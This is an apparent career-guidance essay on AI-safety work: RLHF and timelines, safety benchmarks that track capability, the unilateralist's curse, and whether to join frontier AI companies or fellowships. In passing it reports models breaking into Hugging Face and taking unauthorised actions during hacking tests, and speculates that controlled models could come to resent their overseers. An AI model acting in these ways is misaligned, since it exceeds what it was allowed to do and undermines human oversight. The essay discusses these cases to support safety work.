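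The evidence was poor on both sides. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a successor trained with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better. But the two models may also have been trained on different data. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. If Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, as one observer guessed, then RLHF determined whether people would pay for the product.

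They turned out to disagree less about the size of the effect. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted this and estimated that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. His overall estimate was that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

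Losing a few weeks was worthwhile only if the research taught people something important about alignment. Saying that others would have developed RLHF anyway doesn't help much, because it would mean that Christiano's work did less good as well as less harm. One reader concluded that the work must then have been neutral, but Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner.

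Christiano prefers alignment projects aimed at real failures, such as a model that doesn't give users information it appears to have. He doesn't think every improvement to RLHF counts as alignment research. Someone considering a research job can ask which failure the team hopes to fix, and how it would distinguish fixing that failure from simply making the model more helpful.

### Safety scores that measure something else

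A company that trains a more capable model may also get better safety scores without doing any extra safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how often this was likely. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

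In the table, 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
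| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists tricks for getting harmful answers | -31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | -66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | -87.5% |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Overall, around half the benchmarks largely tracked capability. One of these was a set of questions about social bias, which had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety measure, although its creators had included the questions only for comparison.

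How researchers calculate a score can cause the problem. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60%, while another is right 95% of the time and always gives its confidence as 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a term for inaccuracy. That term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second, so the second model's score is about five times better. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone, which would give both of these models a perfect score, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

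An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high, since a model that repeats fewer myths is more truthful. But a high correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as models get better, so safety researchers may be more useful elsewhere. The correlations also come from comparing different models, and a benchmark that is misleading for that purpose may still be a fair way to test a new technique on a single model. Ren and colleagues accept this but say that once a benchmark becomes popular, people soon ignore such limits on its use.

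These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of 2026 models. Some later experiments are designed to avoid this problem. Carro and colleagues, for example, measured how much a debate improved people's judgement rather than how much they already knew.

Someone offered a job building safety tests can ask how closely models' scores correlate with their capabilities. They can also ask for an example of a very capable model that scored badly, and ask what its developer did about it.

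### Bad laws, misplaced power and resentful machines

Warnings about AI can persuade governments to race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that their country will be safer if it removes safety rules and wins the AI race. An adviser who urges caution by telling a minister that AI will decide which country dominates the century may instead persuade the minister to hurry. A campaign can also become so closely associated with one party that the other opposes it regardless of its merits.

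*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that people exaggerate such dangers. Some people had advised ControlAI, the campaign group Alfour works with, to talk to politicians about current issues rather than extinction. ControlAI ignored this advice, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and won the support of 112 for its campaign on binding regulation and superintelligence. This is good evidence that frank talk about extinction doesn't put off most politicians who agree to a meeting. It is weaker evidence about those who refuse one, or about countries where AI already divides the parties. A job applicant can ask a campaign who its strongest opponents will be and what they are likely to do if it wins.

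Control techniques can also strengthen the wrong people, as Karnofsky pointed out, and Schmied suggests that a takeover by a group of humans might be worse than one by AI. An owner's promises to use AI responsibly may not last. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that Google would allow nothing like unrestricted military use. Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially whatever the government wants, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner tried to prevent the agreement, failed and resigned.

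People should still be able to control AI, because an AI that obeys nobody could also do terrible things, whereas voters and courts have at least some power over people. But anyone who builds tools for controlling AI should find out who will own them and who could enforce the owner's promises after a sale or a change of leadership.

Schmied's most speculative worry is that control will turn AI systems against people. If advanced models behave like humans playing a role, they might come to resent those who confine them. If they have interests, confining them might also be wrong. Neither possibility justifies dropping safeguards while nobody knows what the models would do without them. Developers can still look for easy ways to treat models better, such as letting them leave a conversation, and an applicant can ask whether the team would consider such steps.

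### One optimist out of ten

Some jobs expose people to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. Suppose ten researchers independently discover how to remove a model's safety training, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish the method. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 - 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

This can happen even if everyone is unselfish and no more inclined to optimism than to pessimism. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one person who expected little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

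The remedy is to defer to the group. If the ten researchers vote and publish only with at least six in favour, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 65% to about 1 in 7,000, provided they make their mistakes independently. If they can't safely discuss the discovery, each can imagine how the vote would go. They can also require a larger benefit before acting. In one of the paper's models, where any one of four people could act alone, the best rule is to act only if the benefit seems at least as large as the typical error in their estimates.

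Deferring also stops people from doing good things that most of the group underrates. Suppose publication would be beneficial, but each researcher has a 40% chance of realising it. Someone will almost certainly publish (99%) if they act independently, but the chance falls to about 17% if publication needs six votes. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them.

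*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, punishment and the fear of standing out already discourage people from acting alone, so another rule favouring conformity would slow progress. One reader suggested a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." This is good advice for decisions such as whether to publish a dangerous method. For whistleblowing, whether it is good advice depends on who gets a vote, since an employee who finds that a company has misled a regulator shouldn't leave the decision to the executives responsible. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the group making the decision could include outsiders. A lawyer and a former regulator would be sensible people to ask.

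The unilateralist's curse matters less when people accept a job than when they speak in public, because they can usually leave a job. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies it to advocacy for AI systems that may matter morally, where one premature campaign could make the subject look ridiculous. Applicants for any public role can ask who has to agree before they say something they can't take back.

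### Everyday damage

Most harm is less dramatic. Karnofsky has heard many stories of people who did great safety work but annoyed someone important. For instance, a junior policy officer might publicly call a legislator a coward for accepting a weaker bill, and lose that legislator's vote.

Newcomers can also take up time that other people need. Suppose a mentor has five hours a week for five people, and one of them needs three hours because they haven't learned the basics. The other four get half an hour each. Everyone needs help at first, so this is no reason to avoid asking for it. But the newcomer could agree with the mentor to review the arrangement after a month.

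Bad work does more damage when it is visible. If a charity runs the first AI briefing for a country's parliament and gets basic facts wrong, the members may not come to a better one next year. To reduce this risk, a beginner could rehearse in front of a sceptical civil servant, or help someone experienced with the first few briefings. These harms are usually easier to prevent than the larger ones because a colleague can anticipate them.

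### Two jobs and a one-page check

Here is the check applied to two hypothetical jobs. In the first, an engineer would write tests for a start-up, which AI companies will pay to run the tests on their models. In the second, a spokesperson for a campaign would argue for a law requiring a licence to train the largest models.

| Question | Test engineer | Spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Could the work speed up capabilities? | Yes, if customers use the tests to train better models | Only indirectly, if rivals rush to train before the law takes effect |
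| What might people wrongly believe? | A model with a high score is safe | A model with a licence is safe |
| Who gains power? | Companies that can advertise a good score | The licensing agency, and companies rich enough to comply |
| Who might react badly? | Probably nobody | Industry groups and politicians who dislike regulation |
| Could it wrong an AI system? | Possibly, if the tests put models under prolonged pressure | Probably not |
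| What would be hard to undo? | Little, since the start-up can withdraw a bad test | A false accusation or a broken alliance |
| Who could notice and stop the harm? | A reviewer whom customers don't pay | Allies who see statements before publication |

The main danger in the engineer's job is that the tests will give false reassurance, and the start-up's income makes this worse because the customers paying for the tests prefer high scores. Before accepting, the engineer should ask to see a report in which a paying customer did badly. If there isn't one, the engineer could ask for a written right to publish what each test doesn't cover. If the start-up refuses, it is probably selling reassurance, and the engineer should look for another job.

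The spokesperson has more ways to do harm, but many of them depend on how they do the job. They could accept on the condition that a colleague checks every factual claim and that allies hear about any attack on a politician a day in advance. They should also ask an opponent of the bill how it could backfire. If the opponent shows that it would exempt the most dangerous models, the spokesperson should take the job only if the campaign is willing to change the bill.

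Checking also delays useful work. Suppose a one-year job has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth -10, so accepting at once is worth 8 - 2 = 6 on average. If the job is harmful, a month of checking has a 50% chance of revealing it, and the applicant would then turn the job down. That raises the average to 8 - 1 = 7 for a full year, or about 6.4 for the remaining 11 months, so the check is worthwhile. If a second month would reveal only a fifth of the remaining harmful cases, the average would fall to (8 - 0.8) × 10/12 = 6, the same as accepting at once.

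Few jobs need a month of checking. An evening is enough for a payroll job at a charity whose research the applicant has already looked into, but someone founding a company that might start an AI race should take much longer and consult people who hope the company fails. For most jobs in between, the applicant can write down the most likely serious harm, decide which answers would make them refuse the job, and then ask the employer and one critic about it. Once they have the answers, they should stop checking and decide.

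## Deciding whether to work for a frontier AI company

It is especially hard to tell whether a job at a frontier AI company does harm, because the company's safety work and capabilities work go into the same models. For example, a researcher might find a way to catch a model lying, which could help the company sell a stronger model later. Among people who agree about the dangers of AI, some think these jobs are among the best available and others think nobody should take them.

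### What only a leading company can do

In the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argued that some ways of reducing risk are available only to a company with some of the best or most popular models. Such a company can make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt. It can attract staff by being responsible, which forces rivals to compete on responsibility too. It can also tell the world how the most powerful models behave.

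His example of a cheap measure is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Getting them to work took a good amount of effort, and making them cheap enough for other companies took even more. University researchers might invent such a filter, but they would struggle to find out what it costs to run for millions of customers.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) provides the best evidence that companies copy one another. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy on the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones within about a year. But copying a policy doesn't necessarily make a company safe, since OpenAI had adopted its version well before its models broke into Hugging Face.

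Karnofsky also rejects the idea that companies race only because they fear one another. If everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he expects progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining people want to race and would take over the investment and much of the talent. He said he would be embarrassed if it turned out everyone secretly wanted to slow down.

A year later, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's head of safety both signed (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). This is some evidence against Karnofsky's view, though signing a statement is much easier than slowing down, and the people he most doubted were Elon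 Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and developers in China.

Employees also gain skills, contacts and access to unreleased models. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by someone about to join a company's safety team, adds that insiders can have an effect more directly. They have a manager whose job includes arguing for their work, whereas an outsider has to hope that someone at the company reads their paper and acts on it. But the post also notes that most promising approaches began elsewhere. AI control, for example, came from Redwood Research, a non-profit. A company is therefore a better place to test and apply ideas than to come up with unusual ones.

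### The case for staying away

Critics point out that these companies put most of their effort into making models more capable. They argue that no company knows how to control an AI much smarter than people, so faster progress brings a disaster closer, and that one more employee worried about the risk won't change that.

Critics argue that safety researchers who refuse to do capabilities work can still help a company build more capable AI. A technique that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, and engineers can use a test for dangerous abilities to improve those abilities. A respected safety team also helps the company recruit idealistic people and reassure politicians. If the company falls behind its competitors, managers can move safety researchers onto the next product.

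The critics also doubt that insiders will be able to warn outsiders of danger. The most sensitive information goes to a few senior people. Someone who blows the whistle can rarely do it twice, so they may wait too long for evidence that would convince a regulator. And anyone good enough to be a researcher at one of these companies can probably do good research somewhere else.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepts part of this. He wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He still works there, so he evidently doesn't think this means people should leave.

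People often reply to critics of working at these companies that good alignment research is wasted unless someone there knows how to apply it. The critics answer that ordinary engineers could follow a good published method. Much of this dispute depends on where people expect the solution to alignment to come from.

Suppose a company and a group of outsiders are each trying to solve alignment, they succeed or fail independently, and only one of them needs to succeed. A new employee raises the company's chance by 0.01 percentage points but also speeds up AI development, which leaves the outsiders less time.

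| Company's chance | Outsiders' chance | Employee's contribution to overall success, in points | Fall in outsiders' chance that cancels it, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.002 | 0.0025 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.0095 | 0.019 |

In the first row, the employee's help matters only in the 20% of cases where the outsiders fail, so it raises the overall chance of success by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The outsiders' chance matters in the 80% of cases where the company fails, so a fall of 0.0025 in that chance cancels the benefit. In the last row, the outsiders' chance can fall almost eight times as much before the job does harm. Someone who expects non-profits to solve alignment should therefore be much more reluctant to join a company than someone who expects the companies to solve it.

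### What 11 experts said

80,000 Hours takes a position in between. It thinks a job at a frontier AI company is the best option for some of its readers and extremely harmful for others, depending on the role, the company and the person. It published this advice in June 2023, grew more concerned about the companies over the following year, and revised the advice substantially in August 2024. It hasn't made a major update since, so its comparison of companies is out of date.

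For its original advice, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* prints their answers. Roughly four were open to such jobs, four were against them by default, and three thought it depended on the work. Because 80,000 Hours chose people with a range of views and half didn't reply, the count doesn't show what most experts thought then, let alone what they think now, and the reasons respondents gave are more useful today.

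One of the opponents argued that some problems need many years of work, however good the tools. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without advanced AI to study, or 10 years with it, and humanity has only five years between inventing such an AI and somebody misusing it disastrously. Researchers would do half the work in those five years, but they would need 10 years before the invention to do the other half, so speeding up the invention to less than 10 years away would be fatal.

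An expert on the other side noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field. This expert thought the researcher's later influence and skills could easily be worth more than that. Another said that faster progress might mean fewer organisations building dangerous AI at the critical time. 80,000 Hours mentions a related argument that computing power could pile up during a delay and make later progress more abrupt.

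### Comparing the harm with the help

Even a fraction like 1/6,000 can matter, because the benefit of one safety researcher is also small. One way to compare the two is to estimate how much safety work the world loses when AI arrives sooner.

Suppose 2,000 people do frontier capabilities work, 3,000 people do safety work, and progress is proportional to the number of capabilities workers. One extra capabilities worker then brings dangerous AI forward by 1/2,000 of a year, or a little over four hours, for each year they work. Every safety worker loses that much time, so the total loss is 3,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1.5 person-years of safety work. If a shortage of chips limits progress, 1% more staff might speed it up by only 0.3%, and the loss would then be 0.45 person-years.

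These numbers are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the time that governments and the public lose. Still, it suggests that an ordinary capabilities job does roughly as much harm as an ordinary safety job does good, give or take a factor of about two. Someone who spends two years on capabilities to learn skills would need to become noticeably better at safety work to make up for that harm.

The same numbers help with another disagreement among the experts, over whether anyone can separate safety work from capabilities work. One expert said the boundary is so fuzzy that it often isn't useful. Another replied, in effect, that promising alignment work often advances capabilities, while capabilities work helps alignment only by accident.

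Suppose a year of alignment research also speeds up AI by a third as much as a year of capabilities work. At the higher figure for the safety work lost to faster AI progress, the research loses 0.5 person-years of safety work and gains one, so it is still worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if it sped up AI by more than two-thirds as much as capabilities work. At the lower figure, it is always worthwhile. People can therefore agree that a project mixes safety and capabilities and still reasonably disagree about whether to do it.

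Some capabilities work is also much worse than average. One expert was most worried about work that makes it cheaper to train large models that understand the world, and told students not to worry about their own projects because most don't matter much. Two others thought secrecy was very important, because a published discovery speeds up every company.

### Colleagues and shares

Several experts warned about value drift, a gradual change in what someone believes or cares about that they wouldn't have approved of beforehand. One imagined a person who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends with AI researchers, comes to admire the systems, and ends up thinking AI risk is overblown without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Another had noticed that people at such companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to wishful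 thinking and conformity.

Money can have a similar effect. By September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so employees with shares stood to gain a lot from its success. Until May 2024 OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company.

Recent statements suggest that working at a frontier AI company doesn't always make people less worried. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees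 are more concerned.

These few people chose to speak, and someone who stopped worrying after joining would have less reason to do so. Marks also said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The greater danger may therefore be that employees still believe AI could kill everyone but get used to helping build it anyway. Friends outside the company may notice that change sooner than colleagues who are going through it too.

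### Whether insiders change what companies do

OpenAI's staff showed how powerful they could be in late 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board that was supposed to oversee him.

The safety staff had less success. OpenAI had publicly promised its "superalignment" team 20% of its computing power. Several senior people left in spring 2024, reportedly in part because the team hadn't received it, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. More encouragingly, employees who objected to OpenAI's political activities obtained clarifications and commitments, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*.

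Resigning in public is another way to have influence. At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, for various reasons, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

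Sharma's post had roughly a million views in its first two days, while Coxon's had more than 100 million within days. Fortune (2026) compares Coxon's post with a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, which got 6.1 million views. Coxon's post seems to have reached more people because of better timing rather than a better argument, so the hope of a widely noticed resignation is not a good reason to join a company.

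Coxon's post helped start a public debate. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown in the days that followed. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, so he doesn't deserve all the credit.

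Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than statements. By early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models during tests of hacking ability. Nolan attributes this partly to concern among employees, including the July statement, so staff seem to have had some influence. But the incidents alone gave both companies a strong reason to pause. On 28 August, OpenAI also began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the most capable one it had released.

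Even a short delay has some value. If employees persuade a company to pause, and this postpones dangerous capabilities by two and a half days, 3,000 safety workers gain about 20 person-years in total. On the earlier assumptions, this offsets a year's work by 14 to 46 of the 2,000 capabilities workers. A pause may do more good by making security work possible or by making it easier for rivals to wait.

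Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Employees can win commitments on particular issues and add to the pressure for a pause, but there is much less evidence that they can slow the race for long. 80,000 Hours advises against making influence over a company's culture a big reason for joining.

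### Security, policy, recruiting, sales and communications

Most jobs at these companies are not in research, and they differ at least as much as research jobs do.

| Job | How it could lower AI risk | How it could raise AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Thieves and saboteurs can't reach the models | A reckless company keeps its lead |
| Policy | The company supports a rule that also binds its rivals | The company gets rules that suit itself |
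| Recruiting | A safety team fills a difficult vacancy | Capabilities teams grow faster |
| Sales | Some of the income pays for safety research | Most of the income pays for larger models |
| Communications | The public hears about a failed safety test | Excitement attracts investors and new competitors |

80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is useful whether or not the company is responsible, but that the value of communications work depends heavily on the company. In their 2024 update, 80,000 Hours and Arden Koehler recommend avoiding business, marketing, recruiting, sales and most operations jobs unless the applicant trusts the company enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. An operations manager who works only for a safety team could be an exception.

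Policy staff may do a lot of good. 80,000 Hours has the impression that AI companies were instrumental in getting a US executive order on AI safety. But policy staff also help their employer write the rules for itself and its competitors. An applicant could ask the company for an example of a law it supported even though the law would cost it money.

A recruiter's effect depends mainly on which teams they hire for. Suppose a recruiter fills 20 posts a year, each a month sooner than someone else would have. If two are safety posts and 18 are capabilities posts, the company gains two months of safety work and 18 months of capabilities work. On the earlier assumptions, those 18 months offset between 8 and 27 months of safety work, so the job does harm. The same recruiter would add 20 months of safety work a year by hiring only for the safety team.

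A company pays a salesperson because it expects their sales to bring in more than their salary, and much of the extra income will go towards stronger models. If the salesperson plans to give away half their salary, the donations would have to do more good per dollar than the company's growth does harm. One of the 11 experts was also wary of fundraising and promotional jobs because they increase capabilities without teaching much that is useful for safety work.

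### The dispute over the job board

AI companies placed nearly a fifth of the postings Zurek counted on the 80,000 Hours job board. Critics object that the board describes its jobs as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems, and that readers can go straight to an application without seeing any warning. In 2023 they complained about AI company listings that included IT support, software engineering, product management and prompt writing.

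80,000 Hours removed its listing for a software engineering job that looked too close to capabilities work, and later one for a prompt engineering job. It also added links from the companies' descriptions to its advice about working for them, though an editing mistake removed those links for a few weeks. Its stated policy is now not to list capabilities jobs at frontier AI companies, or any job it thinks is harmful, even if one of its readers might do less harm in that job than another candidate.

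Some critics think safety jobs at frontier AI companies mainly give the public false confidence, so filling them well makes things worse. Others argue that long-term control of superintelligent AI may be impossible, in which case no safety job at a company building it can achieve its purpose. Defenders of taking these jobs reply that the companies will fill them anyway, and that it is better if the people who take them care about the danger.

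If some jobs at these companies lower AI risk, it is reasonable to advertise them. But the critics are right that many readers will take a listing as a recommendation. Applicants should instead investigate each role and company, as 80,000 Hours itself tells them to.

### Before accepting an offer

Applicants should first examine the role. They can ask what the team finished in the past year, what the company did differently as a result, and how much of a normal week goes into product launches. They should also ask whether a manager can move them to other work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for different ones. If the job would mainly speed up AI, the sensible default is to turn it down.

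The next step is to judge the company by what it has given up for safety, such as money, computing power or a release date. The promise to OpenAI's superalignment team shows why the applicant should check that promised resources arrived. Current employees are more likely than most people to believe in the company's plans, so the applicant should also talk to former employees, including at least one who left unhappy.

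The applicant then needs a specific alternative to compare the job with, such as one at a government institute or a non-profit that tests models. These jobs usually pay less, but they offer independence that is hard to regain once lost. Karnofsky said that neutrality was much of what non-profits had to offer, and that he couldn't provide it because of his family ties to Anthropic. Employers may also distrust someone who later applies to be an independent evaluator while still owning shares in an AI company.

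People who find it hard to disagree with those around them, or who couldn't manage for several months without the salary, should be more reluctant to join a frontier AI company. Speaking up can be lonely, as one reader of the 80,000 Hours advice found at 23 after reporting a bullying manager at a media company. Colleagues came forward only after an investigation had started, and the reader quit as soon as it was over.

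Anyone who accepts a job at a frontier AI company should first write down what would make them leave. The conditions have to be specific enough to be hard to explain away later.

| Too vague | Specific enough to act on |
|---|---|
| The company stops caring about safety | It releases a model after its own safety team recommended against it |
| My work turns into capabilities work | For three months in a row, more than a third of my time goes into making models more able |
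| I lose my independence | I keep quiet about a serious danger because of my shares |
| The company becomes too secretive | It asks me to sign an agreement never to criticise it |

The limit of a third is slightly stricter than the earlier estimates require. Under the higher estimate of the harm from capabilities work, someone who splits their time between safety and capabilities starts doing more harm than good when capabilities work takes up 40% of it.

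They should give the list to a friend who has no financial interest in the company, and review it together every six months. It also helps to decide in advance that share payments won't affect when they leave. If shares vest (become the employee's property) every three months, the next payment will always be close enough to be a reason to stay a little longer. Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

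Suppose a bank's security engineer has offers from a frontier AI company and a government institute. The job at the company is to stop anyone from secretly tampering with its models, and the company's last security chief could show that executives had postponed a release to fix a weakness. The institute has two other strong candidates. The engineer could reasonably choose the company, keep a year's expenses in savings, and give the list to a former colleague at the bank. If the company moves the engineer to a team that makes training faster and refuses to reverse the move within three months, the engineer should resign and ask the institute whether it is hiring.

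## Testing fit, getting hired and what to do while waiting

Most people who want to work on AI risk have no job offers, and many can't yet tell whether they would enjoy the work or be good at it. They can start testing this in an evening, and shouldn't quit their jobs until several small tests have gone well.

### Six tests, cheapest first

The hours in the table are rough guesses, while the fellowship lengths come from current programmes.

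| Test | Time and cost | Good result | When to stop or change direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and conversations | 20 hours, free | The person can describe an ordinary week in the job and still wants it | Three people describe their weeks, and all three sound dreary |
| Short course | 20 to 40 hours, often free | They can explain which parts they disagree with | They keep skipping sessions, or are about to start a third course |
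| Public piece of work | About 40 hours | Someone in the field uses it or criticises it in detail | Three pieces get no useful response |
| Volunteer or contract project | 50 to 100 hours, plus any lost income | The organisation uses the work and offers to pay for more | It wants more free work but won't give a reference |
| Fellowship | 10 weeks to five months, usually full-time and paid | The mentor would hire them | They dread the daily work, or the mentor advises against it |
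| Job | A year or more | They solve problems that colleagues couldn't | They have stopped improving, and their manager agrees |

Asking someone what they did last Tuesday reveals more about their job than asking whether they like it. A bad result from a test of fit usually rules out one kind of work rather than the whole field. Someone who finds research papers tedious might still be an excellent head of operations.

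One good course is useful, but a string of them adds little. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* analysed about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 fellowship. Given one applicant on a mentor's shortlist and one who wasn't, picking the one with more kinds of AI safety experience would have identified the shortlisted applicant only 52.5% of the time. Mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose ranking of AI dangers was closest to MATS's own, compared with 3.8% of the fifth whose ranking was furthest from it. The first group may have had good judgement, or may only have read the same things as MATS's staff.

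The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey strongly recommended publishing work, because employers need evidence that a person can do the job and is energetic and reasonable. Marais, the freelance web designer, doubted that writing in public is a good use of time for someone like an operations specialist. That person could instead publish something they would produce at work, such as a plan for hiring ten people in three months.

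Success in a fellowship is also weaker evidence of fit than it looks. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

### The odds of getting a fellowship

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Cleverhack cites estimates of 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes, about 20% for part-time remote ones, and 1.6% for Anthropic's. MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7%).

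If someone applies to ten programmes with a 3% chance at each, and the results are independent, their chance of getting at least one place is 1 - 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. In practice the results aren't independent, because an applicant brings much the same strengths and weaknesses to each programme. In the invented example below, the average chance is still 3%, but a tenth of the applicants are much stronger than the rest.

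| Applicants | Share of the total | Chance at each programme | Chance of at least one place in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 21% | 91% |
| Others | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| Average | | 3% | 18% |

Someone who doesn't know which group they belong to begins with a 10% chance of being in the strong one and a 3% chance of getting into the next programme. After three rejections, those chances fall to about 5% and about 2%. After ten, they fall to about 1% and 1.2%. It therefore makes sense, after three or four early rejections, to improve something before applying again, for example by finishing a project or finding a better referee.

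MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 15.2% of repeat applicants made a mentor's shortlist, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. The repeat applicants may have improved, but people who came close the first time are probably also more likely to try again.

A rejection is weak evidence about how well someone would do the work. MATS used AI to score applications, and almost two-thirds of applicants were eliminated before any mentor reviewed them. In MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, information from the applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts. The coding test helped predict who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards. Because nearly everyone who got in could code well, this result probably understates the test's value.

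*I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships* includes a reply from someone who advises major technology companies on AI safety. Politicians had cited this person's work in parliament twice in the previous year, yet every fellowship had rejected them for at least five years.

Applications also take very different amounts of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is one student's log of seven applications, which took about 60 hours. The ERA application took 3.5 hours and led to an offer, while the MATS application took 22 hours and didn't. The student received three offers, but already had a research paper and an internship testing AI models for weaknesses, so most applicants should expect worse results. SPAR first rejected the student because of a misunderstanding, which emerged only when two mentors asked what had happened. The student recommends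 spending time on MATS's general application because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse their answers. Astra also accepts the same references and coding score as MATS.

### What the success rates leave out

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to such work, and the Talos Fellowship reports 70%. These figures alone do not show how much the programmes contributed to their alumni's careers.

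A programme that admits the most promising applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. If 80% of fellows end up in the field and 65% of applicants who narrowly missed a place do too, the programme raised fellows' chance of entering the field by about 15 percentage points. If both figures are 80%, it added nobody to the field.

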